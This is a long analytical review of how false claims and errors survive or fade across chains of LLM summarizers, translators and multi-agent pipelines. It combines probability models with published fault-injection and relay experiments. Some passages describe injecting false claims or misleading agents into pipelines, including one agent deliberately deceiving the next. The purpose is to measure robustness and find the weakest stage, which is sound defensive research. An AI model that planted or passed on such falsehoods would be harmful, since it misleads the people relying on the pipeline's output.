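Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relayed texts seem more credible but leave readers knowing less. The evidence that readers learn less comes from the test on the library article, in which readers of the relayed version gave only about half as many correct answers. That was a separate survey, with a different text and no reported credibility ratings, so neither survey shows both effects in the same readers. A single text could plausibly have both effects, and the last bridge summary, which is calm and contains no figures, looks like a good candidate.

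The library readers partly noticed the loss. They rated the relayed article 2.86 out of 7 for how much information it gave, compared with 3.49 for the original. But a reader who senses that details are missing still cannot tell which of the remaining statements is false.

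## How survival depends on the number of stages

The more stages a false claim has to pass through, the more chances there are for one of them to drop it. In the simplest model, every stage keeps the claim with the same probability r, regardless of what earlier stages did. The probability of surviving n stages is then r multiplied by itself n times:

survival after n stages = rⁿ

The formula also gives the retention rate per stage when the survival rate over a whole chain is known. In Zeng's relay experiment, the wrong name survived three handoffs in 83 percent of chains in the least reliable message format. The cube root of 0.83 gives a retention rate of about 0.94 per stage. If 97 percent of chains kept a claim over three handoffs, the rate would be about 0.99. After ten stages, the claim would survive in 54 percent of chains at the first rate and 90 percent at the second, so the gap more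 than doubles between the third stage and the tenth.

Both ten-stage figures are extrapolations, because Zeng followed the name for only three handoffs. They are also very sensitive to sampling error. With about 30 chains, a measured 83 percent is compatible with a true figure from about 66 to 93 percent, which puts the ten-stage projection between 26 and 78 percent.

### Why survival curves flatten

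A single rate r is usually wrong, because some claims are much easier to keep than others. Suppose half the claims in a text have a retention rate of 0.99 and the other half 0.6. The average rate at the first stage is 0.795, but applying that average over and over gives a poor prediction:

| Stages | Actual survival, averaged over all claims | Prediction from the first-stage average |
|---|---|---|
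| 1 | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 2 | 67 percent | 63 percent |
| 5 | 51 percent | 32 percent |
| 10 | 46 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 | 41 percent | 1 percent |

The fragile claims disappear first, so the claims that remain are mostly the durable ones. Measured retention would therefore rise from 0.795 at the first stage to 0.986 at the tenth, even though each claim's own rate stays the same. This rise could be mistaken for evidence that later stages preserve claims better.

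This probably partly explains why the library article lost most of its marked elements in the first 20 handoffs and hardly any in the next 80. Projections from the first few stages also tend to underestimate survival when claims differ in durability. They can overestimate it if each stage has to produce a shorter text than the last, because even a durable claim's survival rate may then fall.

After ten stages, a durable claim has a 90 percent chance of surviving and a fragile one has less than a 1 percent chance, so the average of 46 percent doesn't describe any particular claim.

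### Adding correction and return

The formula treats every loss as final, and it doesn't distinguish a corrected claim from a deleted one. A slightly larger model has three states: the text gives the false version, gives the true version, or doesn't mention the matter. Each stage moves the text between these states with fixed probabilities. The following numbers are invented, for a fact that the summarizing model knows fairly well:

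| Text before the stage | False version after | True version after | No mention after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False version | 85 percent | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| True version | 0 percent | 95 percent | 5 percent |
| No mention | 1 percent | 4 percent | 95 percent |

If the text starts with the false version, after ten stages it contains the false version in 20.8 percent of chains, the true version in 46.6 percent and neither in 32.6 percent. With many more stages, the shares settle at 3.3, 46.7 and 50 percent. They settle at the same values if the text starts with the true version, so the final text of a very long chain would reveal almost nothing about which version the first text contained.

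A model is unlikely to know the cost of the Mill Lane repair, so the chances of correction and return are close to zero. If both are set to zero, "no mention" becomes permanent, and every chain that runs long enough ends there. A model might, however, write a popular misconception again after an earlier stage had removed it.

### Drift toward what the model expects

Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a general result of this kind in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. In their model, each learner in a chain infers a language from the previous learner's examples. All the learners start with the same prior, which is how likely they consider each language before seeing any examples. Each learner updates the prior on the examples, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces examples for the next learner. In the long run, the probability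 that a learner has a given language equals its probability in the prior, whatever language the first learner had.

Suppose two languages have prior probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and each learner sees a single example that points to the right language 90 percent of the time. If the first learner has the less likely language, the chance that the chain still has it is 23 percent after five more learners, and it levels off at 20 percent. More reliable examples slow this decline but don't change the final level. If the examples are right 99 percent of the time, the chance is still 63 percent after ten more learners, but it eventually falls to 20 percent too.

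The result depends on how the learners choose a language. If they always pick the most probable one, the result also depends on how much information the examples carry.

A summarizer differs from these learners because it has the previous text and can copy a claim even if it assigns that claim a low probability. This is like learning from very reliable examples, so any drift could take far more stages than a real chain has. A summarizer can also leave a matter out, which the learners can't. The result is still a useful warning about long chains, because the claims a model rates as probable aren't always true. If a model slowly replaced the bridge's cost with a more typical one, the figure would end up at 4.2 million only by chance. The attractors that Perez and colleagues found for tone and length are a similar effect, but they involve properties of the whole text.

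### Survival, new errors and the false share of the text

Even if a false claim becomes less likely to survive with every stage, the text as a whole can become less accurate. Suppose a text has 19 true claims and one injected false one. Every stage keeps each claim with probability 0.94 and adds an average of 0.1 new false claims, which later stages can also drop:

| Stages | Injected claim survives | New errors made so far | False share of remaining claims |
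|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 0 | 5 percent |
| 3 | 83 percent | 0.3 | 7 percent |
| 10 | 54 percent | 1 | 11 percent |
| 30 | 16 percent | 3 | 34 percent |

As the chain gets longer, the injected claim gradually disappears and the models' own errors steadily accumulate. The share of claims that are false rises because stages delete true claims without replacing them and add new false ones. Without the new errors, this share would average about 5 percent at any chain length. It could fall if the stages corrected false claims more often than they introduced them.

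Experiments that report a loss of accuracy over many stages may be measuring any of these quantities. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), for example, reports a simulation of long workflows in 52 professional fields. Even frontier models corrupted an average of 25 percent of the documents' content, through rare but severe errors that compounded. The damage was worse in longer workflows, and letting the models use tools didn't prevent it. The result suggests that strong models may also add errors when they summarize, although the models in the simulation were doing delegated work on documents rather than summarizing them. It doesn't show how long each error lasted.

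### A hundred rounds of translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) followed texts through 100 rounds of translation. In the basic design, a model translated an English text into another language and back, then repeated this with the result. The texts were 450 passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. The two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, are small by current standards.

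The researchers used five standard measures to score how similar each English version was to the original in wording or meaning. To score factuality, they split each version into claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge each claim against the original. The factuality score is the share of claims that the original supports, so it measures how much of the text is false, or at least unsupported, but not whether particular claims survive.

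French, German and Dutch caused much less damage than Chinese or Thai. For each language, the paper gives an "average gradient" of the factuality score, such as −0.004 for Llama with French news translations and −0.018 with Thai ones. These values are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't be the average loss per round over all 100 rounds, because losing 0.038 per round, the steepest gradient in the multilingual chains, would use up the whole score in 27 rounds.

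In a news story that Llama translated through Thai, a lorry driver is fined because slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By round 10, a bus is fined $50,000. By round 50, the bus receives $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion, and by round 100 the compensation goes to a small car. A search for "50,000" would have found the number in all 100 rounds, even though its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a compensation payment.

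The most complex chains passed each text through two or four other languages per round, with a randomly chosen model for each translation. After ten rounds, the original text supported 6.3 percent of the claims in the two-language chains and 5.4 percent in the four-language chains. After 100 rounds, it supported 4 percent in both.

Mohamed and colleagues conclude that more complex chains distort information faster, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the variety of languages from that of the number of stages. A round with four languages takes five translations and a round with two takes three, so by round 10 the four-language chain had gone through 50 translations and the two-language chain 30.

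A translator doesn't have to be terrible to produce such a collapse. If the factuality score behaved like a survival rate, a loss of just under 6 percent per translation would bring it down to 5.4 percent after 50 translations. The same rate would bring it to nearly zero after 100, but the score leveled off at 4 percent. This may be because some late claims were so general that the original still supported them, and the judge may also have made a few mistakes.

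Using two models in one chain didn't have a consistent effect. With French, mixing Llama and Mistral gave slightly worse results than either model alone. With Thai, the mixture did better than Mistral and worse than Llama, as expected if the weaker model causes most of the degradation.

### Rephrasing, temperature and prompts

The researchers also ran chains closer to summarizing, in which models rephrased 30 news texts 100 times with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Similarity to the original text fell quickly. Factuality fell more steadily and hadn't clearly leveled off by the end. Chains that used only Llama lost the least, and chains that mixed Llama, Mistral and a third model, Gemma, lost the most.

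Two further tests used Llama on 30 news texts each. One varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature near zero, factuality in the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. At 1.0, the highest temperature tested, factuality fell fastest and kept falling.

A likely reason is that a model at zero temperature gives practically the same output whenever it gets the same input. Once a round of translation returns its input unchanged, every later round will too, so the retention rate becomes 1 for whatever is left, including any false claim. At a higher temperature, the text can still change in any round. A chain of 100 stages can therefore distort the text no more than a chain of two, or much more, depending on the temperature.

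The other test compared three translation prompts. The strictest one, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, preserved more than the shorter ones. A low temperature and a strict prompt should both make an injected claim more likely to survive, since they help the model copy everything more faithfully.

### What longer chains of mixed models and people add

Jamshidi and colleagues propose a formula for predicting what happens to the error score in long chains. The score h at each agent depends on the previous agent's score:

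hᵢ = α · hᵢ₋₁ + δ

Here α is the share of the previous score that carries over, and δ is a constant contribution from the original prompt. If α is between −1 and 1, the score approaches δ / (1 − α) as the chain gets longer. With an α of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, for example, it would settle at 0.2, so some errors would remain no matter how many agents revised the answer.

The paper's own three-agent chains don't fit this formula. The published averages imply scores of 0.4225, 0.3518 and 0.2724 for the three agents, so the second drop was larger than the first. To match that, the formula would need an α of about 1.12, but then the scores would never converge and the sixth agent's would be negative. The most likely explanation is again the change of model at each position, since one pair of constants can't describe three different models. The five- and seven-agent chains, whose results the paper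 doesn't report, would have been a better test.

Acharjee and colleagues ran longer chains of actual summarizers and compared models with people. Over five summaries, the models generally preserved meaning better, and people added more unsupported content as the chain went on. Unsupported content tended to build up more with Qwen2.5 than with Llama3-8B or Mistral-Saba.

They measured that build-up with an index that averages, over all stages, how far each summary is from following logically from the original. The index doesn't identify individual claims, so a chain that repeats one false claim four times can get the same value as a chain that replaces it with a new false claim at each stage. The index also depends on when false claims appear. In their example about the cause of COVID-19, an accurate first rewrite followed by a false second one gives 0.475. If the first rewrite had been equally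 false, the index would have been 0.9, though the final text would be no worse.

The paper also reports that meaning tends to survive well when a model rewrites a person's summary. Those mixed chains had just two steps, so comparing them with the five-step chains would confuse the effect of mixing people and models with the effect of length. A fair comparison would use the first two steps of the other chains.

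### A theoretical limit on accumulated errors

For agents that make many tool calls in a row, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, proved a limit on how unpredictable accumulated errors can be. They give each response a distortion score between 0 and 1 and add up the scores over T calls. The total can't grow faster than T, but that is true of any score that never exceeds 1. The substantial part of the theorem is about how far the total can rise above its expected value. With a probability of at least 1 − η, the excess is below

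(1 + C) · √(2T · ln(1/η)), where C = α / (1 − βB)

The factor β describes how quickly a response's influence on later ones fades, B is the number of later queries the response can influence directly, and α sets the size of that influence. The theorem requires βB to be less than 1. The limit grows with the square root of T, so it becomes small compared with T in long runs.

In short runs, it rules out very little. For ten calls and a 95 percent guarantee, the excess can be as large as 7.7 even if responses don't influence each other. In the experiments, the total after ten calls was about 5, out of a possible 10.

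Fan and colleagues' measurements are more informative. Three small models made between 10 and 60 calls, and distortion stayed at 0.50 to 0.55 per call, so early and late responses were about equally flawed. But each response answered its own query using a tool that returned stored information, and the researchers scored it against the facts for that query. These results are therefore evidence about the rate of new errors when a chain can always consult its sources. The exact rate also depends heavily on the scoring, since distortion fell by 80 percent when the score counted only similarity in meaning, not matching facts.

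The assumption that influence fades is also doubtful for a last-message chain. The researchers estimated a β of roughly 0.7 for their agents, which means a response's influence drops below 5 percent after nine steps, so they recommend that agents return to an authoritative source about every nine steps. But in a chain that copies well, with a retention rate of 0.99, a false claim takes about 300 stages to fall below 5 percent, and nine stages would hardly weaken it.

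### Why some chains collapse

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports the largest decline. GPT-4.1-mini answered 200 four-option multiple-choice questions from a widely used set of exam questions. A single agent got 90.7 percent right. When agents passed prose messages down a line, accuracy was 41.2 percent with two agents, 43.5 percent with three and 22.5 percent with five, which is below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

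Accuracy fell unevenly, dropping by more than half from the single agent's level at the first handoff, while the third agent made no noticeable difference. The design explains why. In the three-agent relay, the first agent was instructed to analyze the question without answering it. The second agent saw the analysis but not the question, and the third saw only the second agent's message. If the analysis didn't list the four options, no later agent received them.

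The below-chance result may partly reflect sampling error. Each question went through the five-agent relay about ten times, so the roughly 2,000 runs are not independent, and the margin of error is wider than the reported 1.8 points. Some agents may also have failed to choose an option because they couldn't work out what the options were.

On 50 of the questions, a three-agent relay got 58.1 percent right when the message was prose and 75.2 percent when it was four probabilities, one for each option. The gain can't be due to the format alone, because giving probabilities means the first agent effectively answers the question, which it was told not to do in the prose version.

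Ao and colleagues also derive a formula that explains how chains of the same length can behave so differently. Let Y be the right answer and M₀, M₁, …, M_L the successive messages. If each message depends only on the one before, and the last reader makes the best possible use of what arrives, the total loss is a sum over the handoffs:

total loss = I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_L₋₁ | M_L)

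Each term is the information about the answer that one message contained and the next one lacks, so it is either zero or positive. The answer to a question with four equally likely options contains 2 bits of information. Ten handoffs that each lose 0.02 bits lose only 0.2 bits in total, while a single handoff that leaves out the options can lose nearly all the information. This fits both the collapse in the exam relay and the result in Zeng's experiment, where the strong model preserved almost all its facts over six handoffs.

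The losses in the formula concern information about the right answer, so they don't measure how well a falsehood survives. If someone had planted a false option in one of the exam questions, an analysis that left out all the options would have removed it too. A relay that copied everything would have scored far better on the exam but delivered the false option to the last agent.

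## Which stage lets a false claim through most easily

The formula rⁿ applies when the false claim is in the text before the first stage and every stage has the same retention rate. But a false claim can enter at any handoff, and retention rates differ between stages. A stage that cuts a page to two sentences drops far more than one that only adjusts the tone. To protect a chain, it helps to know its weakest stage, but "weakest" can mean at least three things.

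A chain's weakest stage can be defined in three ways. It can be the stage that passes on the largest share of the false claims it receives, as measured by its own retention rate. It can be the stage where an inserted false claim is most likely to reach the end of the chain, which depends on the stages that follow. Or it can be the stage where an inserted false claim does the most damage, for instance because later stages use it in calculations. The same chain can have a different weakest stage under each definition.

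### Stages that accept what they receive

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that the last model in a chain of three almost always repeated an error passed to it. The first model tried to mislead the second, which then reported its conclusion to the third. The third had access to neither the attempt nor the source. Five models from three labs were tested in the last position. When the second model's report was honest, they made no errors in 780 trials. When the first model had interfered, they were wrong 94.7 to 98.0 percent of the time. In the trials where the second model had adopted the error, the third repeated it 751 times out of 757. The five models hardly differed, probably because none of them had anything to check the report against.

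Whether a stage accepts an error also depends on how easy the error is to notice. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six systems of cooperating models. When they raised the share of wrong lines in a faulty agent's code from 40 to 60 percent, three systems did better, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In another case, all six systems accepted a faulty program with a comment that the bug was already fixed. A summarizer could plausibly accept false figures in the same way if the summary it receives describes them as verified.

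A stage instructed to trust its input can let most errors through. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems. In one system, a judge agent reviews answers to questions about tables and sends wrong ones back. The researchers told the judge to trust the answers unconditionally and planted errors in the reasoning behind them. With GPT-5, the system solved only 6.3 percent of the tasks it had solved before. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it solved 70.6 percent, because the model often disregarded the instruction and challenged the errors.

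### From the point of entry to the final text

Suppose a false claim enters the text after stage k of a chain with n stages. Only the later stages can remove it, so stage k's own rate no longer matters. If the later stages act independently, the claim's chance of reaching the end is the product of their retention rates:

survival = rₖ₊₁ · rₖ₊₂ · … · rₙ

Take a chain of five stages with rates of 0.95, 0.95, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.95, in which stage 3 does most of the shortening:

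| Claim enters after | Rates of the stages still ahead | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.95 · 0.6 · 0.95 · 0.95 | 51 percent |
| Stage 2 | 0.6 · 0.95 · 0.95 | 54 percent |
| Stage 3 | 0.95 · 0.95 | 90 percent |
| Stage 4 | 0.95 | 95 percent |
| Stage 5 | none | 100 percent |

A false claim that enters the chain later is at least as likely to survive as one that enters earlier, because it passes through fewer stages, and each stage can only lower its chance of survival or leave it unchanged. The end of the chain is therefore always the weakest point of entry, whatever the rates at each stage. The rates only determine where the chance of survival rises most, which here is at stage 3.

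If each of the five stages introduced one error on average, 3.9 of the five would reach the reader, and nearly three quarters of those would come from the last three stages. The late stages would therefore seem more error-prone to anyone who looked only at the final texts, even though all five stages introduced errors equally often.

The order of the stages also matters, except for claims already in the original document, which must pass all five stages and have a 49 percent chance of surviving in any order. If the shortening stage, where a claim has a 0.6 chance of surviving, came last, claims that entered after stages 1 to 4 would survive 51 to 60 percent of the time. If it came first, they would survive 81 to 95 percent of the time. Shortening late filters out more errors, but a summarizer that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will also drop 40 percent of the true ones at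 that stage. A check that removed only false claims would avoid this loss.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a version of the formula for equal rates. In its model, a vote that leans toward one answer passes through L relay steps, each of which shrinks the lean by a factor γ. The final lean is γ^L times the initial lean, provided the steps are independent and no new evidence enters.

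The assumption that stages keep or drop claims independently is doubtful. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which models the chance that at least one agent in a chain fails, points out that models from the same family often share biases, so their errors are correlated. If two stages each keep 60 percent of claims independently, 36 percent get past both, but if they are copies of one model and always make the same choices, 60 percent do. The 51 percent survival estimate for a claim that enters after stage 1 is therefore probably too low for a chain that uses one model throughout.

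Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, measured how much influence fades along a chain, though for opinions rather than facts. Three models in turn judged whether Taiwanese officials should lose their seats in the 2025 recall votes, and each passed its judgment and a reason to the next. Ten slanted social media comments, which only the first model saw, moved its position by an average of 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the size of the shift differed up to fourfold between models. The shift was still 0.105 at the second model and 0.078 at the third, so the first handoff preserved 61 percent of it and the second preserved 74 percent of what remained. Every model also had official evidence about the case and tended to move back toward its own reading of that evidence. A stage without access to the source can't do that, so a false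 figure would probably fade more slowly.

When a stage merges several summaries, its retention rate also depends on how many of them contain the claim. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) reports that agents combining competing inputs tend to discard constraints that appear in only a minority of them, a bottleneck that straight chains don't have. If false claims behave like constraints, an error from a single chunk of a long document could easily disappear at the first merge, but it would stay if several chunks repeated it.

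### Why an early falsehood can do more damage

The position formula follows only the injected claim and ignores anything that later stages derive from it. Suppose each stage that receives the claim has a 50 percent chance of adding one derived claim, such as a percentage or an explanation. Later stages keep derived claims at the same rates as other claims but derive nothing further from them. A stage can add a derived claim and drop the original, as stage 3 of the bridge chain did. For the same five-stage chain, the average number of false statements in the final text is then (figures are rounded):

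| Claim enters after | Injected claim | Derived claims | Total in all chains | Total in chains where the injected claim survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.51 | 1.24 | 1.76 | 2.70 |
| Stage 2 | 0.54 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 2.43 |
| Stage 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 1.98 |
| Stage 4 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Stage 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A claim that enters after stage 1 survives only about half the time, but when it does, it has 1.7 derived claims on average. Over all chains, entry after stage 3 is the worst in this example, because the claim enters after the strict stage and two stages remain that can add derived claims.

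The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that stages derive a new claim 50 percent of the time. Entry after stage 1 would be the worst if that rate were above about two thirds, and entry after the last stage would be the worst if it were below about 5 percent.

The wrong name in Zeng's briefings belongs near the low end, because it did no detectable damage to the other facts. A cost in a financial report belongs much higher, because an analyst agent's job is to calculate with it. Early errors also have more time to become hard to detect. In Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, 10.7 percent of the altered figures were flagged right after stage 1 and never again, although some of them may have dropped out of the text.

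Errors that nobody planted can also start well before the step that seems to cause the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 88 failed runs of agent systems back to the original fault. In 37 of them, the fault came a median of three steps before the step that human annotators had labeled as decisive. Usually a plan or a fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption, and the decisive step acted on it. These counts can't show how often an early error does harm, because early errors that later steps dropped or repaired would mostly be in successful runs, which the sample excludes.

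### Experiments that vary the position of an error

No published experiment appears to have inserted the same false claim after every stage of a summarizer chain, let alone at several chain lengths. The derivation is therefore the only support for the survival rates in the five-stage example, the benefit of placing the strict stage late and the counts of derived claims.

About 20 chains per position would usually be enough for such an experiment to detect a jump from 54 to 90 percent, but telling 51 from 54 percent would take more than 5,000. A harder problem, which Zeng's experiment also had, is that an experimenter can alter only claims still in the text. Late in a chain these are mostly the durable ones, so false claims inserted there would seem to survive better than they should. Adding a new false sentence at each position, instead of altering an old one, would avoid this bias.

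The nearest thing to a full sweep used arithmetic word problems. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split the work among four stages, each of which after the first saw only the previous output. They injected the same fault, a bogus step and a wrong answer line, at one stage at a time. With Qwen3-14B and 120 problems, the results were:

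| Stage with the fault | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 percent |
| 1, extract the information | 20.8 percent |
| 2, set up the calculation | 20.0 percent |
| 3, compute | 32.5 percent |
| 4, format the answer | 1.7 percent |

The result for stage 4 fits the position formula, since no later stage could repair the fault. But the fault at stage 3 did the least harm, which the formula doesn't explain. If wrong answers survived better the later they entered, accuracy should have fallen from each row to the next. Perhaps the message from stage 3 still contained the correct working next to the wrong answer, and the last stage sometimes used that working.

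Stages 1 and 2 differ by one problem, which is too small a difference to interpret because repeat runs differed by up to four. Stages 2 and 3 differ by 15 problems. Bu and colleagues present the whole comparison as exploratory, and it covers only one model and one kind of fault.

*Sherlock* (2025) reports a similar pattern from more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks, with faults injected into every step. The last steps were the most vulnerable, followed by the first, where a misreading of the instructions can spread to every later step. The middle steps mattered least. Steps that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable. This can be consistent with the finding that merging agents discard minority content, because a step with many inputs has more chances to receive an error, even if it drops most errors that appear in only one input.

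Late errors also do more harm within a single model's reasoning. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that a wrong number in the last step of a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem cut accuracy by 51.7 percent, compared with 14.6 percent in the second step. The paper attributes this to models becoming more committed to their reasoning as they go. A simpler explanation is that the model has no steps left in which to correct the error.

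The other fault-injection experiments tell less about position. In two code-writing systems, Huang and colleagues compared a faulty agent that hands out work with a faulty agent that carries it out:

| System | Score with a faulty agent that hands out work | Score with a faulty agent that does the work |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, five agents in a line | 22.0 | 26.8 |
| Camel, two agents in dialogue | 25.3 | 29.3 |

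The faulty agent further upstream did more damage both times, but the difference was only seven or eight of the test's 164 programming problems.

Huang and colleagues mainly compared system structures. A faulty agent lowered performance by 23.7 percent in linear systems, 10.5 percent in systems where all agents talk to each other and 5.5 percent in hierarchical ones. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent, such as a judge, that sees several agents' answers to the same task. The judge often has a correct version to choose, whereas a stage in a last-message chain has only one.

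Jia and colleagues injected each type of fault at a fixed point, so their results can't separate the effect of position from that of the fault. When they replaced facts with plausible false ones in MetaGPT, a linear system, it still solved 45.3 percent of the tasks it had previously solved when running on GPT-5, and 23.3 percent when running on DeepSeek-V3. With faulty plans, those figures were 55.9 and 43.8 percent, whereas the table-question system kept more than 89 percent. Jia and colleagues credit that system's loop of criticism and revision, but it answered questions about tables and MetaGPT wrote code, so the difference in tasks may explain some of the gap.

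### Predicting a workflow from its single agents

Yu and colleagues propose measuring each agent separately and calculating how an error will spread through the whole workflow. Their method, REPA, runs the same question with and without an injected error. A judge model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, from 0 to 1, on each of four measures: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task.

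For each agent v, two matrices link these scores:

xᵥ(in) = Aᵥ · fᵥ

xᵥ(out) = Mᵥ · xᵥ(in)

Here fᵥ lists the differences in everything that reaches the agent, including injected material and other agents' messages. The matrix Aᵥ describes how these differences combine into a difference in the agent's whole input, and Mᵥ describes how the agent's output changes in response. Yu and colleagues estimate both matrices by regression, typically on about 100 paired runs.

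In a straight chain where the error enters the input of agent k + 1, REPA predicts the difference in the final output by multiplying the matrices of every agent from there on:

ŷ = MₙAₙ · … · Mₖ₊₁Aₖ₊₁ · z

where z is the initial difference. This is the position formula with matrices in place of retention rates. With only one score, and three agents that pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 of a difference, an initial difference of 0.6 would end as 0.6 · 0.9 · 0.5 · 0.8, or about 0.22. Unlike a retention rate, an agent's response can be greater than 1, so REPA can also represent amplification. If the workflow branches, it adds up the contributions of all the paths.

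Yu and colleagues ran six workflows with each of three Qwen models on question answering, mainly with questions that require facts from several documents. The rank correlations between predicted and measured responses were 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83. A regression of the final output on the injected error, which ignored the agents in between, reached only 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36.

REPA was much better at ranking responses than at predicting their size. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on scores that run from 0 to 1, hardly better than the direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. It also predicts how much the output changes, not whether a particular claim survives. It might therefore help find the weak points in a summarizer chain, but it couldn't supply survival rates like those in the five-stage example.

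The same experiments compared an error in the input that all agents share with an error that only one agent receives. Averaged over the six workflows, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all agents saw the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. In a workflow where all agents exchange messages, one model's accuracy dropped from 38 to 8 percent when all the agents saw the error.

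A false claim inserted at a single handoff can still be harmful. When one agent in these workflows received the error, the other agents still had the correct material. In a last-message chain, every stage after the insertion has only the altered text, so it is closer to the case where all agents see the error.

REPA can also help locate the source of a fault. An agent's output may be poor only because its input was, so the method takes each agent's decline in performance, subtracts the part that earlier agents' declines explain, and selects the agent with the largest remainder. Yu and colleagues tested this by making one agent return a placeholder instead of doing its work. REPA identified that agent 77 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a method that used only each agent's own change. A placeholder is much easier to notice than a wrong bridge cost, though, so this may be an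 easy version of the problem.

### Where to supply evidence

Yu and colleagues then used REPA to choose one agent to receive evidence. For each question, a search program selected passages from a collection of documents. The researchers gave these passages to no agent, to the agents at the start, to every agent, or only to the agent REPA had selected.

Giving evidence to the selected agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over giving no evidence, and used 16 percent more tokens. It also beat giving evidence to the starting agents with all three models. Compared with giving evidence to every agent, it used 55 to 60 percent of the tokens, and accuracy was 2 points lower with one model, 4 points higher with another, and more than 2 points lower with the third. The experiment shows where evidence improves answers in general, but it didn't test whether evidence removes a false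 claim, because none of the questions contained an injected error.

Bu and colleagues took a chain with a fault at stage 1 and showed the original problem to later stages. Showing it to stage 2 raised accuracy from 20.8 to 53.3 percent. Showing it to stage 3 as well raised accuracy to 60.0 percent, and including stage 4 made no further difference. Much of this gain had little to do with the fault, because access to the problem also raised accuracy from 56.7 to 86.7 percent in a chain without one. A single call given the whole problem got 83.3 percent right, so dividing the work into stages had caused many of the errors.

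Giving the source to the second stage worked well because the false claim always entered at the first. Someone who runs a summarizer chain usually doesn't know where a false claim will enter, and a second stage that has the county's report can't correct an error made at stage 4. If the last stage had the report instead, it could check for errors from every earlier stage, but by then the false cost may have become "far over budget", which is harder to check.

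## How the model, the instructions, the message format and source access change the outcome

A developer who can't predict where a false claim will enter a chain can still choose the models, the instructions, the message format and the material each stage can read. Some of these choices make every stage copy claims more reliably, whether the claims are true or false. Others change which claims a stage drops. To remove false claims and keep true ones, a stage needs some way to tell them apart, which more reliable copying doesn't provide.

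### Five formats and two models

Zeng had models relay briefings of twelve facts in five formats, with every stage of a chain using the same one. The strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts after six handoffs in every format. The weak one, the small Qwen model from the changed-name experiment, kept 61 to 82 percent when a grader answered questions from its messages. String matching gives a similar range and shows when the weak model lost the facts:

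| Format | What a message looks like | Facts left after 1 handoff | Facts left after 6 handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prose | Prose, with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly | 94.7 percent | 81.5 percent |
| Free prose | Prose, with no further instruction | 87.3 percent | 70.7 percent |
| Fixed fields | The same six labeled fields in every message, such as people, quantities and prohibitions | 84.2 percent | 80.0 percent |
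| Triples | Lines that each give a subject, a relation and an object | 83.0 percent | 64.5 percent |
| Key-value lines | One line per fact, with a label that the model chooses | 72.5 percent | 59.3 percent |

With fixed fields, the weak model lost many facts at the first handoff, when it had to sort a prose briefing into six fields. After that, each stage received six completed fields and filled in the same six again, so every fact had a set place. The loss over the next five handoffs was only about 4 points, compared with about 17 in free prose, where each stage wrote the message anew.

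The later loss could be small because the conversion removes all the fragile facts and leaves only durable ones. But key-value lines lost even more facts at the start and still drifted about three times as much as fixed fields. Zeng also looked only at facts that were correct after the first handoff. With fixed fields, 94 percent of them were still correct after the sixth, compared with 74 to 85 percent in the other formats. The retention rate per handoff was therefore about 0.99 for fixed fields and 0.94 to 0.97 for the rest. Zeng tested only one fixed-field format, which was written in JSON, a common data format, so the advantage could partly come from the model's familiarity with JSON.

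After six handoffs, strict prose still scored 6 points higher than fixed fields on question answering, a gap that could be due to chance. Zeng extrapolates that fixed fields would overtake strict prose around the ninth or tenth handoff.

None of this helps against a false claim, because a format that gives every fact a set place does the same for false ones. In the changed-name experiment, each format preserved the wrong name about as well as the true one.

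The stage at which a false claim enters also matters more with a rigid format. A false claim in the original briefing has to survive the conversion to fixed fields. If the weak model treats it like a true claim, it has about a 75 percent chance of lasting six handoffs. A false claim that enters just after the conversion avoids that risk and has a 94 percent chance of lasting the other five. In strict prose, the corresponding figures are 82 percent and no more than 85 percent. Fixed fields therefore work well for a correct text but poorly for one in which an early stage has already made a mistake.

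A stronger model also preserves more of both the true and the false claims, so the false share of the text stays about the same. But it makes fewer new errors, whereas the weak model sometimes kept a name but attached it to the wrong role. The stronger model should also be better at correcting errors when it has evidence to check them against.

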